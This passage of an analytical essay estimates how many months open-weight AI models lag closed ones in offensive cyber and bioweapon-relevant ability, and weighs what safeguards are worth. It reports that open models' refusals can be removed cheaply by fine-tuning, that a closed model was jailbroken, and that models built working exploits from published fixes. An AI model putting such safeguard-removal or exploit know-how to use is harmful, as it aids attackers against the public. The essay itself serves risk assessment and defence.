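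AISI said in July that it would repeat its study on Kimi K3 once the weights were released, but it does not appear to have published the results. The closest substitute is Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, for which the firm ran its own copy of the model. Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve any part of CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it at the end of 2025, and closed models began solving scenarios in early 2026, so open models were at most about half a year behind. On FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find new vulnerabilities in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but solved nothing.

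Irregular thinks that Kimi K3 has enough security knowledge and that its main weakness is reliability over a long operation, which includes recovering from setbacks and turning a partial break-in into a complete one.

### First success, average score and reliability

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten runs. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, so an open-weight model matched that milestone only three months later. Judged by average progress, the open models look much further behind, as these comparisons show:

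| Yardstick | Open model | Closed models at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete run of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 months |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 months |
| Success on AISI's narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
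| Average progress in The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Measuring the lag by first success tends to give short lags, because one lucky run is enough. It is also noisy, since one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best closed models completed the range in six and seven runs out of ten, which makes them much more reliable tools.

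How much reliability matters depends on the attacker. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, someone who can keep trying has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 90% chance in 22. Persistence can make up for a weak model if the network is unmonitored, but on a monitored network the failed runs might alert the defenders long before one succeeds. First success is probably the better measure for a group that wants to break into any of a thousand small companies, while a group that wants to shut down one particular power grid needs reliability.

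Partial credit can mislead in the other direction. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 of 16 points, or 34%, in Bugcrowd's own ExploitBench runs. If AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3's 32% on the same scale, the two models are nearly level and the lag is only three months. But Claude Mythos averaged 9.90 points in the same runs and reached the top stage on 21 flaws, while GPT-5.5 reached it on two. Kimi K3 could therefore be three months behind GPT-5.5 but very far behind Claude Mythos, which came out in the same month as GPT-5.5.

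Bugcrowd's testers gave Mythos occasional hints, which may partly explain why it reached the top stage on half of the flaws, while Anthropic counted complete exploits in only 14% of Mythos Preview's attempts. Bugcrowd's figure is also a share of flaws, whereas Anthropic's is a share of attempts.

### What the attacks cost

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to run, so an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI compared costs in July at the developers' advertised prices. A full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on narrow tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

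A model with a low price per run can still have a high price per successful attack, which is the cost of a run divided by the chance that it succeeds. A model that succeeds once in ten runs needs ten runs per success on average, and one that succeeds seven times in ten needs about 1.4. The weaker model costs less per success only if each of its runs costs less than a seventh as much. GLM-5.2 would not meet that condition, because its price is more than half of Opus's. V4-Pro easily would, but it made less progress in The Last Ones than a closed model from the previous autumn.

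In spring 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind. The best open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones. Extra spending can make the same model more capable.

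GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress, more than open models' whole lag. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up the difference by spending five times as much on a cheap open model. This may not work for long attacks, since GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones even with 100 million tokens.

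In a newer comparison, two open models matched or beat every closed one. A Security, an Israeli firm, built web applications with planted flaws and ran seven models inside its own attack software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86%, the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model in the test. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, against $9.54 for Gemini and $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, more than Gemini, so open models aren't always cheaper.

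A Security's labs had 14 flaws each, so the scores of 93% and 86% correspond to 13 and 12 out of 14, and the ranking may depend on a single flaw. The costs also leave out parts of the system, such as the search for leads. Anthropic's models were not in the test. Planted web flaws are probably too easy to distinguish between strong models. If so, the lag disappears because all the models score near the top.

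An attacker mostly cares whether a model is good enough for the job he has in mind, and an open-weight model can be good enough even if closed models are six months ahead. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke into six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. The model worked backward from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from a victim who only loaded a malicious page. Anthropic's researchers got GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, to chain two known flaws into a Chrome exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

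### Is the lag getting shorter?

Open-weight models' lag shortened between 2025 and 2026. CAISI's results from late 2025 are consistent with AISI's earlier estimate of a six-to-ten-month lag. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, it scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a set of tasks based on published software flaws. Opus 4, which was about half a year older, scored 66.7%. On Cybench, another benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%.

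Those results also show how much the measured lag can depend on the benchmark. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench, ahead of the older closed model Opus 4, but its 42.2% on CVE-Bench was far behind Opus 4's score.

Since early 2026, the cyber lag has mostly stayed between four and seven months, with no clear trend. It is also unclear whether the lag in cyber differs from the lag in other abilities. In 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model in cyber ability and GPT-5.2, which was six months old, in overall ability. Epoch AI instead found a longer lag in cyber than overall. Its cyber index shows a lag of six to seven months, while its general capabilities index shows a lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the general lag at three months on average, or about 7 points.

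The lag may now grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because tighter US rules have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have made distillation harder. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. The article also cites a general index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, though the index's publisher had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. The nine-month figure is a projection, and it concerns general ability rather than skill at cyberattacks.

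Meanwhile, closed models have improved again. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But it failed every time on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into that network in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed. The cost of a typical successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to about 40% of that with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

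Haigh expects open models to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Adding his estimated lag of four to six months to September gives January to March, if open models catch up with this jump as quickly as GLM-5.3 caught up with part of April's. Testing open models on Zero Energy would be a good way to check the forecast, though they might need the same luck as the Astra models, which reached protected systems from outside through a mistake in the simulated network's router. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

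## How far behind are open-weight models on biological weapons?

Open-weight models are probably two to six months behind closed ones in biology, but the evidence is much weaker than for cyberattacks. AISI could build a simulated network and watch a model break into it from start to finish. Nobody can run a test like that for an epidemic, so researchers test parts of the problem, such as whether a model can answer a virologist's questions. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path to an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make the agent and release it, and could fail at any stage.

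### What researchers can test

Most of the evidence comes from question sets, which test what a model knows or whether it can work out why an experiment failed. Newer tests give the model software and a longer computer task. Uplift studies compare how well people do with and without a model, and a few have taken place in real laboratories. These come closest to measuring the danger, but they are expensive, slow and ethically constrained (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, *BioTIER*).

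Comparisons between open and closed models therefore rely mostly on question sets. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, these are the only biology tests whose results are easy to compare between developers and over time. But Mueller and Donoughe (*SecureBio AI*, February 2026) still considered it an open question how the scores translate into real-world risk.

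### Has anyone published a lag in months?

No government body appears to have published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag in biology. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks, as did its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI. CAISI also estimates an overall lag, but biology counts toward it only through mixed science tests such as FrontierScience, which CAISI says combines problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

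GLM-5.2 did fairly well on those tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 74.5% on FrontierScience, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, it scored 91.4%, between Opus 4.8 at 90.9% and GPT-5.5 at 95.5%. Each score has a standard error of two to three points, so the tests show that GLM-5.2 was near the closed models but not how many months behind it was.

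SecureBio's figure of about four months, from its article on BioTIER, appears to refer to general ability. SecureBio has also published a dashboard of biology scores covering nine companies and more than three years. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which SecureBio calculates by the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Somebody could use it to estimate the lag in biology the way Barry did for cyberattacks.

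### How the models score

The best-known biology benchmark is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Many of the questions depend on know-how that textbooks leave out. When the test came out in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

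Closed models have improved since then. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and published results for its successor in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology | 52.0% | 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | 60% |
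| World Class Biology | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all of SecureBio's question sets. Its gain over GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology is probably smaller than the table suggests. SecureBio puts the gain at about nine points, which implies that it later measured GPT-5.5 at around 59%.

These tests don't measure lag very well because the scores rise slowly. The best score on the virology test rose by about 10 points in the 14 months from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or 0.7 points a month. If an open model scores 3 points too low because of how someone ran the test, it will look about four months further behind than it is.

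Refusals also distort the comparison. In another SecureBio test, on dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio corrects for this by scoring only the answered questions, but those may be easier or harder than the rest.

Closed models may also have stopped improving much on such tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step up in biology from earlier models. If closed models level off, open ones will eventually catch up on these tests, though they may remain less useful to working biologists.

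OpenAI has started using harder tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 results that seven academics haven't yet shared publicly. In another, the model has to invent new methods in computational biology. Both tests are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't use them to measure how far behind an open model is.

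The few direct comparisons suggest a short lag. An independent safety evaluation compared Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model Moonshot released in January 2026, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were about two months older. It found that the models had similar dual-use abilities, meaning abilities useful for both legitimate research and weapons work, and that Kimi K2.5 refused fewer dangerous requests. However, "similar" is a loose standard, and a test that can't distinguish between strong models will make any lag look short.

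Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several open-weight models and found them "quite comparable" to frontier models. The team also found that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra doesn't say how far behind the open-weight models are, and "quite comparable" could cover a difference of several months.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests and then trained it further on biology.

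Extra training removed nearly all of the model's refusals without damaging its other abilities. On one test of dangerous biology questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts. Anyone who tested only the released version would have badly underestimated what an attacker could get from the model.

Even so, the altered model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, by one point, and did worse on all the others. It still couldn't match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so SecureBio's results imply a lag of about four months, and the internal tests imply a longer one.

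Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability that was already freely available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They admit that the comparison underestimates the other open models because they didn't train those models further, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss even smaller.

If every developer compares its new model with the best open one already available, each release can look like a small step, and the next developer then starts from a higher level. Ten releases that each add a little danger could together add a lot, although no developer took a large risk. To know the total effect, a developer would also have to compare its model with a fixed standard of danger.

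The study is now mainly of historical interest. Since August 2025, Chinese companies have released models including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out eight months after o3. If open models have improved as much in biology as they have overall, the best ones are well ahead of any model Wallace and colleagues tested.

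### What happens in a real laboratory

A model that scores well on written questions may still be little help in the laboratory. The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial of 153 novices that the research group Active Site ran in 2025. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled parts of virology research.

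The trial found no statistically significant difference in how many people completed the whole series. Marshall and colleagues note that very few people in either group did, which made a difference harder to detect. Those with AI models showed some signs of doing better on individual tasks and getting further through them. The researchers estimated that having a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced novices' success by a quarter or more than doubled it.

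SecureBio and RAND later analyzed participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only thing holding novices back. Newer models may give novices fewer wrong answers, though they won't improve their manual dexterity.

A smaller trial with ten novices also found no significant effect. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The existing trials tested models that are now more than a year old, but their results are still relevant because today's best open-weight models are probably at least as capable as the closed models of mid-2025. The results suggest that a novice who downloaded an open-weight model as capable as those tested would still be likely to fail, though it's very uncertain how much the model would improve his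 chances.

Novices gain much more from AI when they work only on a computer. In a study published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but they did worse than the models working alone.

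Experts may gain more in practice because they know what to ask and can recognize bad advice. In a test Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs planned a catastrophic biological attack. Their work scored 0.64 out of 1 with Anthropic's model and 0.37 with only the internet, and none of the plans was fully viable. No laboratory trial appears to have tested experts, although a small group of trained people is probably a more serious threat than a large group of novices.

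*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, warns that it could also become easier to turn AI advice into real experiments as automated laboratories mature. According to the review, it is unsettled whether an open-weight model gives an attacker more than published data and search engines already do. None of the benchmarks above can answer this question about marginal risk.

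### When the lag stops protecting anyone

The lag protects people only while open-weight models are below the level of ability that an attacker needs. Suppose a model has to reach some fixed level before it can help a novice make a known weapon. Closed models reach it in January, and open models are always six months behind. If every closed model blocks the novice, he can't get the help he needs until July. After that he can download an open model that is good enough, even though open models are still six months behind.

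By then closed models have improved for another six months, and their safeguards still matter for attacks that need the added ability. Those safeguards no longer protect against the original attack, unless the attacker doesn't know about the open model, can't run it or gives up after a refusal.

Open-weight models may already have passed one such level. OpenAI first applied its High rating in biology, for models that could meaningfully help a novice, when it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It has since given the rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the fastest and cheapest, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card*. In December 2026, open-weight models would fall short of ChatGPT Agent only if they were well over a year behind, and the estimated lags in general ability, cyberattacks and biology are all much shorter.

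But it's unclear whether ChatGPT Agent was dangerous, since OpenAI rated even GPT-5, released a month later, High only as a precaution. According to Marshall and colleagues, Google DeepMind placed both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for such weapons, although Gemini 3 Pro reached a lower alert threshold. The companies define their levels differently, so these ratings don't necessarily conflict.

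If the High rating was right, an attacker can now download a model that could meaningfully help him, and OpenAI's safeguards do little to keep that level of help from a determined person. If OpenAI was being too cautious, the safeguards at that level weren't preventing much yet, and there is still time before open models become dangerous. For novices, the laboratory trial's results fit the second interpretation better, but the range of uncertainty is too wide to rule out the first.

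No developer has said that its model has reached the next level, which for Anthropic is CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. If a closed model reaches CB-2 first, the lag of open-weight models will determine how long its safeguards can keep that ability from attackers.

Even then, the time before an attack could be much longer than the lag. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the release-date lag from the time a particular person takes to switch to a substitute, and both from an actual attack. A biologist with his own computing equipment might start using a new open model within days, then need many months in the laboratory. Someone with no scientific training might never be able to carry out an attack.

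An attacker who switches to an open model also avoids account monitoring, which catches some people. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts and reported them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

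People can easily strip refusals from an open-weight model, so its developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing a very small set of the most dangerous material from the training data. Nearly all of biology would remain, because only a tiny fraction is especially useful for causing a catastrophe.

OpenAI tried a mild version with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had its data reduced this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the reduction had no substantial effect. This doesn't show that removing everything dangerous would fail, since a model can still learn a subject from half the material.

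A 2025 experiment by AISI and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI had better results. The researchers filtered dangerous biology much more thoroughly from the training data of small models. Those models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material for much longer than models with other safeguards did, and their general abilities didn't suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so the filtering might not hinder an attacker who already has the right documents very much.

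Filtering is also vulnerable to the weakest-link problem. If one maker of open-weight models removes the material and an equally capable maker doesn't, attackers will use the second maker's model. And a maker that leaves the material in can't recall its model later. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on biological tasks done on a computer, gives this as a reason to safeguard open models especially carefully. It suggests blocking the most dangerous biological abilities for everyone and giving accredited researchers access to some of the others.

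Guerra would like safeguards that nobody can remove, but says it's unclear whether researchers will ever develop them. Her team's strategy also relies on checking orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early and responding quickly to attacks. These measures work the same way whichever model an attacker uses.

### Specialized biological models

Besides chat models, the AI models that researchers use to predict the shapes of proteins or design new ones could also help with a biological weapon, and open versions of these have their own lags. AlphaFold 3, a leading model for predicting protein shapes, had an open-source competitor called Boltz-1 within six months, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

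In other areas there is no lag because the leading tools are open from the start. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool about ten times as fast as its predecessor, as open-source software. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete viruses that infect only bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses may be useful in medicine, but the result shows what experts can already do with freely available models.

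Developers of open biological models often leave dangerous data out of training as a safeguard. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that this may not work well, because further training could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that general-purpose AI agents can help people remove safeguards from these models and let experts test far more designs than before.

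The safeguards on closed chat models still help somewhat here, because most people would need help to use specialized tools. In SecureBio's test of a protein-design project, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any other model on the steps it attempted but refused the highest-level planning. An attacker could ask an open-weight agent instead, though it might be less reliable. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), which tested agents on ordinary biological data analysis, found that the best open models often produced workable methods but failed to deliver the final result more often than closed ones. Those tests date from January 2026, before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out.

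## What is a safeguard worth while the substitutes are weaker?

Open-weight models lag frontier models by some months in both cyberattacks and biology, so a well-guarded frontier model can keep its newest abilities from many attackers for about that long. The value of that delay depends on whether attackers will wait and whether anyone uses the time to make attacks harder.

### The adaptation buffer

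In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls these months an adaptation buffer, a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare.

Toner argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. A government can therefore keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but it can't for long prevent others from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the power grid. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone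 with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She concludes that trying to keep dangerous AI from attackers indefinitely would be both ineffective and oppressive, but that delay is still valuable. Developers can gain time to prepare by holding back the spread of an ability, and researchers can gain it by forecasting the ability earlier. AISI's test on the Zero Energy network is a recent example of such forecasting. Help Net Security reports that after the two Astra models broke in, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to revisit their risk assessments, months before it expects open-weight models to have similar abilities.

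For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for materials, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

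*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by when they act. Some make a harmful use of AI harder or riskier to attempt, some stop the attempt from succeeding, and some limit the damage afterwards. For an attack on the power supply, examples of each could be better intruder detection, AI-assisted defenses and spare equipment. An attacker can't get around most of these measures by switching models, but the developer whose safeguard provides time to adopt them usually doesn't control whether anyone does.

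### A five-month window

Suppose a closed model released on January 1 is the first that can break into a common kind of hospital system, and an open-weight model gains the same ability on June 1. Attackers using such a model would cause $40 million of harm a month. The closed model's safeguard stops every attacker who tries to use it, and hospitals that start in January can repair half of the vulnerable systems by June. The table shows the harm over the year under these invented figures.

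| | Nobody repairs anything | Hospitals repair half by June |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $480 million | $340 million |
| Safeguard; blocked attackers drop the attacks they missed | $280 million | $140 million |
| Safeguard; blocked attackers carry them out after June | $480 million | $240 million |

In the second row, the harm starts in June and lasts seven months. If nobody uses the window, the safeguard avoids $200 million of harm. If hospitals use it, the safeguard and the repairs together avoid $340 million.

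The safeguard doesn't account for all of the larger figure. If hospitals would have repaired their systems just as fast while under attack, harm without the safeguard would have been $340 million, so the safeguard is still worth only $200 million. It is worth more if the quiet months let hospitals repair more systems than they could have under attack. If they would have repaired only a quarter of the systems while under attack, harm without the safeguard would have been $410 million, and the safeguard would be worth $270 million.

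In the third row, the attackers are patient. Without repairs, the safeguard only postpones the harm. With repairs, half of the postponed attacks fail too, and the safeguard is worth $100 million.

A gang that extorts money every week is closer to the second row, since it can't easily recover a lost month of work. People planning a single mass-casualty attack are closer to the third row. Some of them will lose interest or get arrested during the five months, but against the rest, a safeguard helps only if somebody else uses the time.

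On June 1 the open model passes the fixed level of ability that the hospital attack needs, so the January safeguard stops only attackers who don't switch to the open model. The safeguard still hurts the developer, because it wrongly blocks people who maintain hospital systems. Loosening it for that one ability would then do the public fairly little harm.

### Why a short lag can protect continuously

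By June, though, the closed developer may have a better model with a new dangerous ability that needs a safeguard. Suppose this happens every five months. The June model can attack water-treatment plants, and open models match it in November, just as the next closed model appears. At any moment there is one dangerous ability that attackers can't get from an open model. If the lag were ten months, there would be two. With the five-month lag, if blocking each ability saves $40 million a month, the safeguards together save $480 million a year, although none of them is useful for more than five months.

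The blogger Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years and will probably stay ahead. If they do, this protection could last a long time.

But attackers keep every ability that open models have already gained. After two years in the example, closed models would have introduced five dangerous abilities, and attackers would have four of them. Safeguards on the fifth would prevent $40 million of harm a month, while the other four could cause $160 million a month unless defenders had done something about them.

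The example also assumes that each new ability makes a new kind of attack possible. This is plausible for cyberattacks, because defenders keep fixing vulnerabilities and an attacker needs a better model to find the remaining ones. It is less plausible for a known virus, which doesn't get harder to make as models improve.

### What defenders did with the time

The clearest attempt to use a period when substitutes are weaker began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Its researchers had already used the model to find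 a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On at least one test it took much less time, as GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in August. In October Anthropic replaced the program with three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The least restricted tier is for organizations that are authorized to test systems such as power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic and the US government vet these organizations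 together.

OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, which has fewer restrictions for vetted security customers than for the public. In June, OpenAI also started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software. It has published some impressive discoveries, such as the 81 serious Firefox flaws, but does not appear to publish a running count of repairs.

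The table compares the figures Anthropic (2026) currently publishes with those in a May message on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026). The figures cover only flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source software.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

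Maintainers repaired about 100 flaws a month during this period. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years. Outside security firms have reviewed only 6,376 of Anthropic's almost 38,000 candidate flaws. The company describes human review as the step that limits how fast it can report flaws, and fixing them is even slower.

The position may be a bit better than these figures suggest, because some of the reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked at 34 reports sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low severity and hadn't yet assessed the other nine.

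Garrity counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger lists about a fifth of the findings, which may explain part of the difference from 629. He also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws he could credit to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. The low number could also mean that the repairs came in time or that few attackers had a comparable model, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

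Large companies have repaired much more. Anthropic's survey of some Glasswing partners found that they had identified at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but it doesn't include how many they fixed. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update, compared with around 100 in a normal month, and credited AI for the increase, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Until customers install a fix, publishing it can help attackers, as when GLM-5.3 worked backward from Mozilla's fixes to break into Firefox.

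It's unclear how much of this repair work depended on restricting the models. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a project from before Glasswing that used Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, to find 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Defenders can find a lot with a model that attackers also have. Early access gives them a chance to fix the flaws that only the newest model can find, before attackers can look for them.

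The restriction was also imperfect. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after its June release because of a jailbreak, and restored access between late June and early July, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic offre Claude Mythos 5 con Claude Security*. A jailbreak can end a safeguard's protection months before any open model catches up, although the developer of a closed model can at least repair the weakness.

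### Could blocked answers slow rivals down?

In the examples so far, open models catch up on the same date whatever closed developers do. But safeguards might also postpone that date, because an open-weight model trained on a closed model's answers can't learn from answers the closed model never gave.

The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's classifiers may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly on ExploitBench. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. If Moonshot did so, it would have collected many answers about programming and general knowledge but very few about exploits, because the classifiers block them.

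In the earlier formula, suppose the frontier model is at 100 and the open model would otherwise be at 70. If the open model reaches only 60 because it can't train on answers the frontier model blocks, a strong safeguard on the frontier model removes 40 units of help instead of 30. But a rival can train on whichever closed model blocks the least, so this benefit has a weakest-link problem too. If Anthropic blocks exploits and another frontier developer doesn't, Moonshot can learn them from the other developer's model.

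This is only a hypothesis, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

- Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, at most about six weeks after Fable 5 came out, and Fable was unavailable for part of that time. Moonshot could have used older Claude models, but those were easier to get hacking help from.
- An earlier Moonshot model had the same weakness. Kimi K2.5 did well on structured cyber tasks in January but was worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at finding and exploiting flaws, as Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports. Exploits may simply be harder to learn.
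- GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits by August, so blocked answers didn't hold back every Chinese developer for long.
- OpenAI thinks that ordinary coding answers may teach skills that carry over to attacks.

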